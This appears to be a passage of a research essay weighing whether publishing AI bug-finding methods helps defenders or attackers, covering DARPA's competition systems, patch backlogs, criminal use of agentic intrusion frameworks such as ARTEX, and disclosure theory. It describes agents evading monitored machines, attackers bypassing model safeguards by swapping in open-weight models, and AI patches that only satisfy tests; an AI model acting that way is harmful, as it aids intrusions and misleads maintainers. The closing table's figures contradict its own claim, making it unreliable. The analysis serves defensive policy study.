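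However, starring a repository takes one click, and a fork may sit unused. Anthropic merged no improvements into its repository, from outsiders or anyone else, between 5 October and 4 December. Nobody has published a study of how many defenders adopted a method because they read about it, or how many bugs they fixed as a result.

The public cases are a poor substitute for such a study. A maintainer who tries a free scaffold, spends $100 and finds nothing has little reason to write about it, so the published success rate is surely too high. But a bank that finds vulnerabilities in its own systems has good reason to keep quiet. There may be many more users than the public cases show, with worse results on average.

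### The systems from DARPA's competition

The largest release of scaffolds was compulsory and came from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 to produce systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges built from open-source projects. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for AI models. The scoring favoured repair, with up to six points for a patch and up to two for a proof of vulnerability.

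DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, of which the systems found 54 and patched 43. The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities. The average cost was about $152 per task.

Teams had to agree to release their systems under an open-source licence before they could enter the final or accept prize money. DARPA (2024) said this would speed up the technology's spread among security specialists and software developers. When the results came out, DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said defenders needed the tools because adversaries were using AI too. The programme manager, Andrew Carney, told reporters he hoped developers would use the technology while writing their code (CyberScoop, August 2025). These are good reasons to give defenders the systems, but they assume that defenders will be able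 to use them.

Chin, Kim and colleagues examined the code of all seven systems more than half a year after the final and found them "largely unusable outside their original teams" (*OSS-CRS*, 2026). The teams had built them for a cloud environment that no longer existed. Atlantis, the winner, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Users also could not easily combine one team's bug-finder with another team's patcher. In a 2026 conference talk, also called *OSS-CRS*, Chin listed two of the seven repositories as archived, three as inactive and two as active.

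Four of the seven teams tried to make their systems usable by adding a standalone version or instructions for running the system locally. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) announced a version of Buttercup, the runner-up, that runs on a typical laptop with a model budget suited to a single project.

Chin and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Atlantis, then built a common framework to get around these obstacles. Moving three of Atlantis's bug-finding components into it took about eight days of one person's work in total and left the main analysis almost unchanged. They ran the components on a single machine, with up to 24 hours and $50 of model use for each project, and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects. By the time they wrote the paper, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed one, and not yet responded to the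 other six.

Eight days of engineering were enough to get the technique working again after the competition, but the people who did the work already knew the system. A volunteer who maintains an image library would need far longer, and would first have to believe that the effort was worthwhile.

The finalists have continued to use their systems. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that the FuzzingBrain team has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and that maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. Team Atlanta has found 25 in 16 projects, with nine fixed. A third team has found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten in other software. DARPA and its partner agency helped by adding $1.4 million in prizes for teams that applied the technology to real software.

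In all of these examples, the original teams ran the systems and the maintainers received the results. That can work well. On *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, Jeff Diecks says maintainers of the printing system CUPS welcomed FuzzingBrain's bug reports and patches. Other projects objected when a team's first contact with them was an AI-written patch.

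The clearest sign of maintainers using the technology themselves is their use of a by-product, the new fuzzing harnesses that teams gave some projects after the competition. Woeste thinks these harnesses probably rediscovered several of the competition's bugs, since the projects had fixed them before the official reports arrived. Maintainers could use a harness immediately because it fitted into their existing testing and didn't require them to run an AI system.

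### From a report to a fix

A bug report protects users only once someone fixes the bug. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had disclosed, or about 12 per cent.

This figure does not measure the share of real bugs that maintainers eventually fix. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without outside review, and Anthropic warns that some may be false positives. A maintainer may also reasonably decline to act on a report that outside firms have confirmed, for example because the faulty code is not normally reachable. Maintainers may also fix a bug without Anthropic learning of the fix.

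Timing also distorts the figure, because the total includes reports that Anthropic had only just sent. Its public ledger lists several findings with a commitment date of 31 October, two days before the count. Maintainers who received those reports could hardly have released patches by then. Measuring how fast maintainers work would require tracking reports of the same age and counting how many had patches after, say, 90 days.

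Even if half of the unreviewed reports were false, the known patches would cover only 18 per cent of the rest. To have fixed half of all 5,087, maintainers must have made about 1,900 fixes that Anthropic missed, three times as many as it knows of. That seems unlikely, so there is probably a large backlog. The figures do not show how much of it is old or dangerous, or how many users have installed the existing patches.

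Part of the backlog is at Anthropic, in findings not yet reported to maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest duplicated bugs already reported, and others were waiting because Anthropic and its partners lacked the capacity to report them. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews on 8 October. By 2 November there were nearly 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews, so a better search method would mainly add to the backlog.

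When a published method reaches people who can find bugs but cannot check or fix them, that work falls to maintainers, who have backlogs of their own. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports after a flood of plausible but worthless AI submissions. According to Lair, the share of reports they could confirm had fallen from above 15 per cent to below 5 per cent. Valid reports can also cause resentment. Chin and colleagues mention that FFmpeg's maintainers criticised Google for sending real bugs without patches.

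One remedy is to filter findings before reporting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. FuzzingBrain's record, with patches for 58 per cent of its finds, also looks much better than Anthropic's. This may be because FuzzingBrain reported far fewer bugs and sent patches with at least some of them, but the two groups' reports also differ in age and in the projects they cover.

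AI-written patches are a less certain remedy. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found that 20 to 40 per cent were wrong despite passing every automated check. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without breaking something else. They often blocked one route and left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The researchers chose hard cases, so the models may do better on routine bugs. But a wrong patch that passes its tests is in one respect worse than an open bug report, because the maintainer will think the problem is solved.

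## Do attackers use published methods and agent code?

Attackers run published agent code, and by the autumn of 2026 they were doing so on a large scale. Many downloaded a finished scaffold, whereas most of the defenders who have described their work borrowed an idea and wrote their own. Nearly all of the code attackers are known to have downloaded is for breaking into live systems. Scaffolds like Anthropic's or Cloudflare's, which search source code for unknown bugs, hardly appear in the public record of attacks.

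This record depends heavily on what investigators can see. They can recognise a released program by how it behaves on the systems it attacks. But a skill stays on the attacker's own machine, and a new tool built on an idea from a write-up has nothing that links it to the write-up.

### Released code in real intrusions

An agentic offensive framework is ready-made penetration-testing software that uses AI agents to carry out stages of an intrusion. It is intended for people who have the target's permission, but an intrusion without permission involves the same stages.

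Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes an early case. A hacking group with suspected links to China used two such frameworks, HexStrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent cybersecurity platform in East Asia. HexStrike explored the targets' exposed systems, and a separate memory program recorded the findings, which the agent used to choose its next scanning tool. Strix, which coordinates several agents, looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real. Google thought the combination could run with little human oversight, but did not report what the group's members did by hand or whether they got into either organisation. It bases the tracker on investigations by its incident-response arm Mandiant, data from its Gemini models and its own research, but does not specify which of these revealed the group's activity.

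Much more is known about ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 put on GitHub in July 2026. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains its design. ARTEX has no model of its own, so an operator connects it to one and gives it a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, worker agents carry them out with security tools, and the framework records assets, findings and progress in a shared graph. The operator has relatively little to do once a task begins.

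ARTEX's developer said it was for authorised testing, but criminals and spies were using it within weeks of its release. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports malicious use since at least August, in industries including finance, healthcare, energy and defence. Attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another operation compromised customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup and gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 further customer accounts. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) puts the AI fees for some campaigns at up to $1,500, a small sum for a criminal group or a state.

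On 30 October, Google and Mandiant published *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), a guide responding to recent intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX and similar frameworks to automate much of the work. In September, Google had described only the more advanced attackers as beginning to move from prompting a model to running agents. Less than two months later, it thought these intrusions common enough to tell organisations how to recover from them.

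The security company CrowdStrike had published a detailed account of one operation the day before. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that a China-linked group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The group was experienced, having been active since 2021. A human operator directed a hierarchy of agents, mostly running on a DeepSeek model. The agents shared what they learned, changed course when a route failed, and avoided machines with security monitoring software. In one intrusion, planning alone used roughly 1.4 billion input tokens. A victim's logs would not contain that figure, so CrowdStrike had probably seen some of the operator's records.

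Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026) lists government, telecommunications, semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy among the sectors attacked, and reports that CrowdStrike confirmed at least nine compromises. Nine is less than 5 per cent of the targets, although CrowdStrike may have missed some. A low success rate matters less when an operator can attack 200 organisations in under two weeks.

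Other operators have been less selective. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that the cloud security company Wiz calls ARTEX-Harvester. Between late October and mid-November, Wiz linked it to activity at more than a dozen organisations, with varying confidence. The agents tried stolen credentials, open storage, and sign-up and password-reset pages, often at several organisations at once. In one successful case, stolen credentials gave the operator access to a company's private code. The agents used that access to reach the company's cloud systems, where they collected more credentials and eventually gained administrator control of a cluster of servers.

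Attackers use other frameworks too. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) summarises the 16 November edition of Google's quarterly tracker. An attacker used Cairn, another multi-agent framework, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Between late August and early October, someone else used a customised platform built on PentAGI to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities. Google describes both frameworks as automating separate steps of an intrusion, which leaves people to choose the targets and connect the steps.

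The most authoritative confirmation comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but it is also the least detailed. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a 30 November alert to which Canada's Cyber Centre contributed, names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. The alert does not describe any single incident or what the human operators did. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

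These accounts are not fully independent. Google owns both Mandiant and Wiz, the FBI draws on security companies' research, and CISA refers its readers to Google's guide. The companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe. Even so, Google, CrowdStrike, Cisco and CISA each have their own information about the attacks, and they agree that outsiders are running released frameworks against real victims. Their agreement is weaker evidence of how many attacks there are. McCarthy and Ramati count twenty further "related incidents" disclosed in about three weeks, but the companies that disclosed them may not have known which tool the attackers used.

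### Why public frameworks are easy to recognise

ARTEX does little to conceal its activity. In the campaigns that Wiz tracked, agents put words such as "pentest" and "recon" in the names of the accounts and resources they created, and numbered their tasks in sequence. Investigators could link separate intrusions to the same operator by following the numbers from one victim to the next. The agents also produced a lot of traffic because they tried many routes at once. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) says that attackers who use these frameworks give up stealth for speed.

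Many operators are careless as well. ARTEX's web console was open to the internet by default, and operators often left the default password in place. Researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed consoles by early November, according to the FBI, and Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable installations of PentAGI. Some of these probably belong to legitimate testers, so the figures are not a reliable count of attackers. But an attacker's open console can give investigators information that a victim never has. Wiz used one operator's leaked logs to reconstruct an attack from both the attacker's and the victim's side.

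McCarthy and Ramati have also seen attackers use custom frameworks and general-purpose agent software such as Hermes. Attackers with private tools are harder to identify. A skilled group with its own scaffold has no reason to label its work or leave a console open, and a victim might notice only that the intrusion was unusually fast. The share of AI-assisted attackers who rely on public code is therefore probably lower than it is among the known cases.

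This gives defenders a small advantage when attackers choose a well-known tool. A security team that learns to detect ARTEX at one company can look for the same signs elsewhere. The advantage may not last, since anyone who copies the code can change the labels. The FBI also warns that even if the traffic sets off alarms, the attack can finish before anyone has coordinated a response.

### Skills and data sets

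Google's May tracker also contains the clearest case of attackers reusing a skill. Google saw them experimenting with "wooyun-legacy", a public Claude Code skill distilled from more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases that the Chinese bug-bounty platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. Google thinks the skill steers the model to read code like an experienced researcher and find logic errors it might otherwise miss.

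Google mentions the skill while discussing groups linked to China and North Korea. It uses the word "experiment" for what the users did, but does not name them, any victims or any bugs they found. Its explanation of what the skill does is plausible, but Google does not compare the same model with and without the skill. One reason to doubt that the skill helps is that both sets of security instructions that Dhakal and colleagues gave to Codex made it slightly worse at breaking into small web applications. The skill's collection of real cases contains more than a set of instructions, so it could do better, but many of the cases are over a decade old and current models may have learned much of the material in training.

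The example matters more as a warning about how published material is packaged. The WooYun cases existed for years before anyone turned them into a skill that an agent could use, and few people would have read 85,000 of them. The skill disclosed no new bugs, so a publisher who checked only for unpatched vulnerabilities would have found nothing to remove.

Investigators will rarely see this kind of reuse, because the attacker loads the skill on their own machine and it never reaches the victim's network. A company that provides a model over the internet might notice the skill's text in a user's requests, but nobody can when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately.

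Attackers also reuse information about individual bugs, which is easier to document. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) counts 215 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first half of the year, and 66 of them had public proof-of-concept exploits. Recorded Future cautions that a public exploit may be untested or unreliable, and it does not show that attackers used it. For the other 149, attackers presumably wrote their own exploits or got them privately.

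Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test proof-of-concept exploits. Google thought the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an attacker called knaithe, who collects disclosures of vulnerabilities that let someone run code remotely in a GitHub repository called 1DayNews. This is a rare visible sign of an attacker reading published material systematically, but the disclosures cover individual bugs, not methods for finding them.

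Attackers can also disguise malicious skills as useful automation. Recorded Future cites a February report of such skills for the agent OpenClaw. Defenders who install a stranger's skill therefore risk installing a malicious one, which is one reason to prefer skills from a known publisher.

### Ideas taken from a write-up

Suppose a criminal read Anthropic's April post, copied its plan of ranking files and giving each one to a separate agent, and found a zero-day in a popular program. The criminal would run the search on their own computer, using source code that anyone can download. Months later, a victim might recover the exploit. It would show the flaw and perhaps how the criminal used it, but not how they found it or what they had read. Most vulnerabilities look the same whether a person, a conventional testing tool or an AI agent found them.

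Even a full description of the criminal's scaffold might not show whether it was copied from a published method. Anthropic's plan is simple enough to reinvent, and Quarkslab and Cloudflare built scaffolds with some of the same stages, so a resemblance would be weak evidence of copying. Defenders like Niels Provos say which publication prompted their work, but an attacker has no reason to. Without a confession, investigators would need the attacker's notes or conversations with a model.

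The strongest case of AI-assisted discovery by criminals shows how little evidence investigators usually have. Google's May tracker describes several criminal groups that planned a mass attack using a zero-day in a popular open-source administration tool. The flaw let anyone with a valid username and password skip the second login check. It arose because a programmer had hard-coded an assumption about whom to trust. Language models are increasingly good at spotting this kind of mistake, which conventional scanners tend to miss.

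Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw, though it doubts that the model was Gemini. Its evidence is the style of the exploit code, which had long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. An attacker could remove these signs in minutes, and they don't show which scaffold the criminals used or where they got their method. Google worked with the vendor to disclose the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

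A Google analyst quoted in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) thinks there are probably many more AI-made zero-days than anyone can trace. That is a reasonable guess, given how fragile the clues are. But we would also see little evidence if few attackers had learned anything from write-ups, so the lack of evidence can't support a confident claim either way.

The exploit_agent case comes closest to showing attackers using a published idea. In April, Carlini and colleagues had warned that a patch reveals the bug it fixes, and had shown a model writing exploits for known Linux vulnerabilities. Google's November tracker, as Riley summarises it, describes exploit_agent as a framework that continuously turns patches for popular web applications into exploits. It compares the code before and after each patch announcement, identifies the likely flaw, drafts an exploit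 and runs it without waiting for a person. The operator had connected it to several commercial and locally hosted models. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers turn patches into exploits without human involvement.

Google learned of the framework because it was on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and planting backdoors on websites, so some or all of the stolen data may have come from older methods. The find shows that somebody built an automatic system and attacked real sites, but it is weaker evidence of how often the automatic exploits worked. People still had to set up the system and presumably decide what to do with the stolen data.

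Nothing in Riley's account connects exploit_agent to Anthropic's post or to any other publication. Security researchers compared patches by hand long before language models existed, so its author hardly needed a write-up to think of doing so. The configuration file contains a comment in Russian with an instruction to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat", which sounds like an AI coding assistant addressing its user. If a model wrote much of exploit_agent on request, the operator may have needed neither a published scaffold nor much programming skill.

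Attackers can also move quickly without any special framework. In late August, attackers combined two zero-days in PaperCut's print-management software. After the flaws became public, security researchers, including some at Huntress, used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits written with a model's help. The attackers needed a description of the bug and a capable model, both of which were available to anyone by then.

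### How much the frameworks add

According to CISA's alert, the frameworks "do not change" the techniques that attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. They do let attackers work faster, against more organisations and by more routes at once. CISA therefore gives familiar advice: install patches promptly, take systems off the internet where possible, use strong authentication and limit what each account can do. These measures do work against agents. In one case recorded by the FBI, ordinary security software blocked an ARTEX agent's attempts to reach the servers that control a Windows network.

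But attackers can do a great deal of harm with old techniques by working quickly and at scale. Many organisations have survived with weak defences because skilled attackers had limited time and went after richer targets. The FBI notes that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, which were rarely worth a human expert's time. If an agent can check these systems for a few dollars, being unimportant no longer protects them much.

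Recorded Future concluded, more mildly, that most AI-related activity in the first half of 2026 added to existing techniques rather than replacing them. Attackers used models for separate tasks, such as writing parts of malicious programs or working out what was on a phone's screen, and fully autonomous operations were rare. This is good evidence about that period, but ARTEX appeared in July, so the finding cannot show that the autumn's reports are exaggerated. Recorded Future itself pointed to a July incident at the AI company Hugging Face as proof that agents could now carry out a whole attack with limited human help.

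It is harder to tell how much of the autumn's increase came from publication, because better open-weight models appeared in the same months and attackers could have connected them to general coding agents. On the small web applications that Dhakal and colleagues tested, specialised systems scored only 5 to 10 points higher than a plain coding agent. Those tests are closer to what ARTEX does than to searching source code, so they give some reason to think attackers would have managed fairly well without ARTEX.

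However, the tests gave each agent one target at a time, so they did not measure what seems to be ARTEX's main attraction. It lets a single operator manage many intrusions, with a shared record of what every agent has found, which a plain coding agent does not provide. Attackers also got results without the most capable models available, which suggests that the framework helps. On the attacker-controlled installations that investigators examined, the most common models were from DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family, which the FBI says showed no observable guardrails when users described the task as penetration testing.

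Vapor Panda had years of experience and could surely have written its own scaffold, yet it used a free one. Using a free tool presumably saves less skilled groups even more work. The FBI believes that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, and the many consoles with default passwords are consistent with that. Cisco Talos thinks the open-source release and the continued supply of copies "almost certainly" helped different groups adopt the tool. Nobody has measured what those groups would have done without it, but so many probably wouldn't have chosen it if it saved them no work.

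Attackers may also find it easier than defenders to use somebody else's code. A bank has to fit a scaffold to its own systems, sort real findings from false ones and fix the real ones, while an intruder can run the same program against hundreds of strangers' systems and ignore every failure. Popularity on GitHub is a poor guide to how much such code is used. ARTEX had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars after ten weeks, far fewer than Anthropic's public scaffold has now, but ARTEX has more documented use.

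Once attackers have the code, the author can do little to stop them from using it. Autumn-27 took down the original repository on 8 October, after reports of abuse. Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days later. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition were still circulating in November.

These findings apply only partly to the publications that AI developers usually produce. ARTEX starts with an organisation and looks for any way in, often a stolen password or a careless setting. Anthropic's scaffold searches source code for bugs, and somebody must still turn a bug into a reliable exploit and find victims who run the software. Recorded Future similarly argues that only a small proportion of newly discovered vulnerabilities are likely to become threats. If a company has left an older weakness unfixed, a new zero-day is a slow and expensive way in for most criminals.

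Considering only the benefit to attackers, the case against releasing a complete penetration-testing framework is now fairly strong, while the case against describing how to search source code rests mostly on inference. The groups that would gain most from such a description want zero-days for valuable targets, and they are also the most likely to build private tools and keep them hidden.

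## Does publishing methods favour defenders or attackers on balance?

Publishing a search method helps defenders on balance if it prompts many defenders to search who otherwise wouldn't have, and if they fix most of what they find before attackers use it. Neither condition holds very well now, so releasing a polished tool that finds and exploits bugs probably does more harm than good in the short run. The harm is much smaller when attackers could easily have devised the method themselves, as with a short description of a simple scaffold.

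### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, for fear of misuse. It called the staged release that followed an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The phrase came from computer security, as did many of the objections, such as the claim that secrecy is futile because malicious people will build their own version. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns against assuming that lessons about software bugs apply to AI research. It proposes questions for working out whether a publication will increase or reduce misuse. The questions leave out the other benefits of open science, so an expected increase in misuse counts against publishing but doesn't settle the decision.

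The first factor, counterfactual possession, is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out or hearing it from each other. They would almost certainly get Anthropic's simple April scaffold this way. A library of prompts that a security team has refined over months is harder to reproduce.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside this argument, along with the argument that a publication adds little to what is already in print. They think researchers should ask themselves what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule when several groups are each waiting for another to go first, but it is less convincing when a comparable scaffold is already public, because nobody can withdraw it and publishing another may change very little.

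The effect of publication also depends on whether attackers can understand and apply the knowledge. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a method but not to invent it. Who falls in that zone depends on what the publisher releases. A general insight helps experts who had not quite reached it, while code helps people with less skill, since an expert could have rebuilt the code from the paper. By this reasoning, a write-up of a search method mainly helps competent programmers, and a framework like ARTEX helps beginners. But free code also saves experts time, as Vapor Panda's use of ARTEX suggests, and this reasoning underestimates that benefit.

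Among defenders, a published scaffold mainly helps those who can run one but don't have time to build it, perhaps a mid-sized company with a few security engineers. Cloudflare and Visa could build their own scaffolds, so they needed little from anyone else's. A volunteer who maintains a small library may be unable to run a scaffold or check what it reports.

Finally, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a good defence exists and how easily it spreads. For software bugs, both answers favour defenders. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. They contrast this with a 2003 case in which a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand all over the world.

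A discovery method falls somewhere between a single bug and the lock. Programmers can't patch the method itself, only the bugs it finds, so defence takes thousands of small repairs by people who mostly don't know each other. For a browser that updates itself every few weeks, this works almost as well as it does for a single bug. An old router that nobody updates is more like the lock, because its bugs stay unpatched.

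Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI research. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which are much harder to change than code. Misuse of a bug-finding method exploits code, so their argument applies less strongly to it.

### The case for openness

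The argument over whether to publish security flaws predates these AI tools. In 2001 Scott Culp, manager of Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and claimed that everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves (Schneier, 2001, *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*).

The classic defence of publishing vulnerability details is Schneier's essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He argues that secrecy works only if attackers can't find bugs by themselves and companies fix bugs the public doesn't know about. He thinks both assumptions are false. A vulnerability mostly hurts a product's users, so its maker has little reason to spend money fixing it. Companies ignored bugs that researchers reported privately and dismissed those announced without details as theoretical. They started fixing bugs routinely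 only after researchers published full details. He thinks private reporting with a deadline works because researchers can still threaten to publish.

Marcus Ranum, who built some of the first commercial firewalls, argued against disclosure. He wrote in *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game* (2007) that the rate of new vulnerabilities was "pretty much a constant" after more than ten years of disclosure, and that disclosure had produced a grey market in exploits and free publicity for security companies. Weld Pond, a hacker, conceded in an exchange with Ranum that withholding details would reduce vandalism by amateurs, but said that attackers who could find or buy their own bugs would then be able to use them for months.

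Neither Schneier nor Ranum offers much data. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for some and could not rule out that people go on finding bugs in a piece of software at a constant rate for years, which is roughly what Ranum suspected. Rescorla also worked out when a researcher who has found a bug should disclose it. If C<sub>pub</sub> is the cost of attacks after disclosure, C<sub>priv</sub> the extra cost when criminals find the bug first and use it secretly, and p the probability that criminals would otherwise rediscover it, disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

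p × (C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) > C<sub>pub</sub>.

If public attacks would do 100 units of damage and secret ones a further 25, disclosure reduces expected damage only when the chance of rediscovery is above 80 per cent. That condition was hard to meet when bugs were hard to find. AI makes rediscovery more likely, which strengthens the case for reporting bugs promptly.

Only part of this debate carries over to methods. Schneier's point that attackers can manage by themselves does, at least for simple methods, but his point about pressure mostly doesn't. Publishing a method doesn't embarrass a particular company into releasing a patch, as publishing a bug can. Many of the people who are slow to fix bugs today are also volunteers with too many reports to read, and publicity doesn't give them more time. Rescorla's formula doesn't carry over directly either, because it assumes that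 a fix arrives with the disclosure.

Anthropic relies on a different precedent, the fuzzer, which is an automatic tester that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Carlini and colleagues recall that when the first fuzzers came into large-scale use, people worried that they would help attackers, and they did. But fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool, and projects such as OSS-Fuzz devote a lot of resources to running them. The Anthropic researchers expect language models to become a standard defensive tool too "eventually", after a difficult transition in which attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly.

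Happe and colleagues think AI agents differ from fuzzers in two ways. They say fuzzing needs the kind of infrastructure defenders have, which limits who can do it. This is debatable, since anyone can download a fuzzer and run it on a laptop. They also say that someone still has to turn a fuzzer's findings into an attack, while an agent can go on to break in. This difference is real, and it matters more now that GLM-5.3 can write exploits for anyone who runs it. Anthropic described its scaffold before such models were widely available, when publishing favoured defenders more because they only needed to find a bug, while attackers also had to exploit it.

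Another reason fuzzers ended up favouring defence is that two people who run the same fuzzer on the same program tend to hit many of the same crashes, so a maintainer who runs it first leaves less for an attacker to find. AI agents' findings seem to overlap less, judging by how much Cloudflare's single runs missed, so the next person to look can still find plenty.

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the bolder argument that defenders should build offensive agents themselves, to learn how attacks will happen and fix the weaknesses first. They say that being unimportant no longer protects an organisation, because an agent that can try thousands of targets cheaply makes a profit even if nearly every attempt fails. In their view, safeguards such as filtering the training data, teaching a model to refuse, and screening its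 answers all fail once the attacker controls the model.

Zhuo and colleagues advocate offensive research but would still withhold the most dangerous tools. They want to keep offensive agents inside audited, isolated test networks, release versions in tiers according to how capable they are, and give the public only defensive agents trained on what the offensive ones discover. Restricted models can leak and outsiders can rebuild them, a weakness that Zhuo and colleagues identify in other people's safeguards but that also applies to their own plan. The plan also assumes that a defensive agent can't easily become an offensive one, yet an agent that can explain the root cause of a bug has already done much of an attacker's work.

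Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, comes closer to arguing for wide release. Attackers who used a closed model risked having the provider's logs later expose their methods and targets. Open-weight models removed that risk, so restricting the best closed models now mainly handicaps defenders. Saxe would spread AI among defenders even if attackers sometimes got it too. He is writing about models, but he also expects a black market in scaffolds. If one develops, withholding a scaffold will achieve less, because criminals will be able to buy a similar one.

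### The case for restraint

An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close all of them. Rescorla cites a theoretical argument by Ross Anderson that this difference favours the attacker when a program contains a great many bugs that are each hard to find. A defender who searches ten times as hard as the attacker may still miss the bug that the attacker finds.

This suggests that the effect of publishing a method depends on the software. Guido (2014), in *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, distinguishes programs with few bugs, such as the remote-login tool OpenSSH, from those with many, such as the parts of browsers that run JavaScript. Programmers rewrite the buggier software so often that they probably add bugs as fast as they remove them. Anyone who spreads tools for finding bugs in such software is, in his words, "arming your adversary", because defenders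 will never remove them all. Guido makes an exception for fully automated searching, which might in theory let a program's owner find nearly all the bugs at once. AI has brought that possibility closer, but nobody has yet shown that a large program has no bugs left.

Even finding every vulnerability would protect nobody until someone wrote the patches and users installed them, and a better search method does not reduce the backlog of unfixed reports.

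Users can also avoid the safeguards of the model a scaffold was written for by connecting the scaffold to an open-weight model. A developer might release a scaffold believing that the model will refuse an obviously criminal request, or that the provider will notice and close the account, but neither protection applies after such a switch. Safeguards inside the scaffold can fail too. Happe and colleagues imagine a toolmaker who carefully restricts an agent to its permitted targets, only for a user to swap in a stronger model that gets around the restriction in an unforeseeable way. They hesitate to blame the toolmaker for the resulting harm. In their view, AI agents favour attackers in the short term, though they may one day give small organisations security testing that they could never afford before.

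A decent reply to the point about safeguards is that a plain coding agent also improves with each new model, as it did on the XBOW web applications. The advantage of having an old scaffold could well decline over time, even as the attacks get worse.

Needing only one flaw is also a smaller advantage for attackers than it seems, because most criminals have easier ways in than a new zero-day, and a company with several layers of defence, like Visa, can survive a serious bug in one program.

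### A worked example

A small model with invented figures shows how these considerations interact. Suppose a collection of programs contains N hidden bugs. Attackers find a share a of them and defenders find a share d. Defenders fix a share f of their finds in time, meaning before any attacker uses them. If the two sides search independently, the number of bugs that attackers find and can still use is

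exposed bugs = N × a × (1 − d × f).

Suppose attackers find 2 per cent of the bugs before a method is published and 5 per cent afterwards, while defenders find 5 per cent before and 40 per cent afterwards. In this example, publication helps defenders far more than attackers.

| Situation | a | d | f | Exposed bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| After publication | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 40 |
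| After, if defenders find every bug | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 25 |
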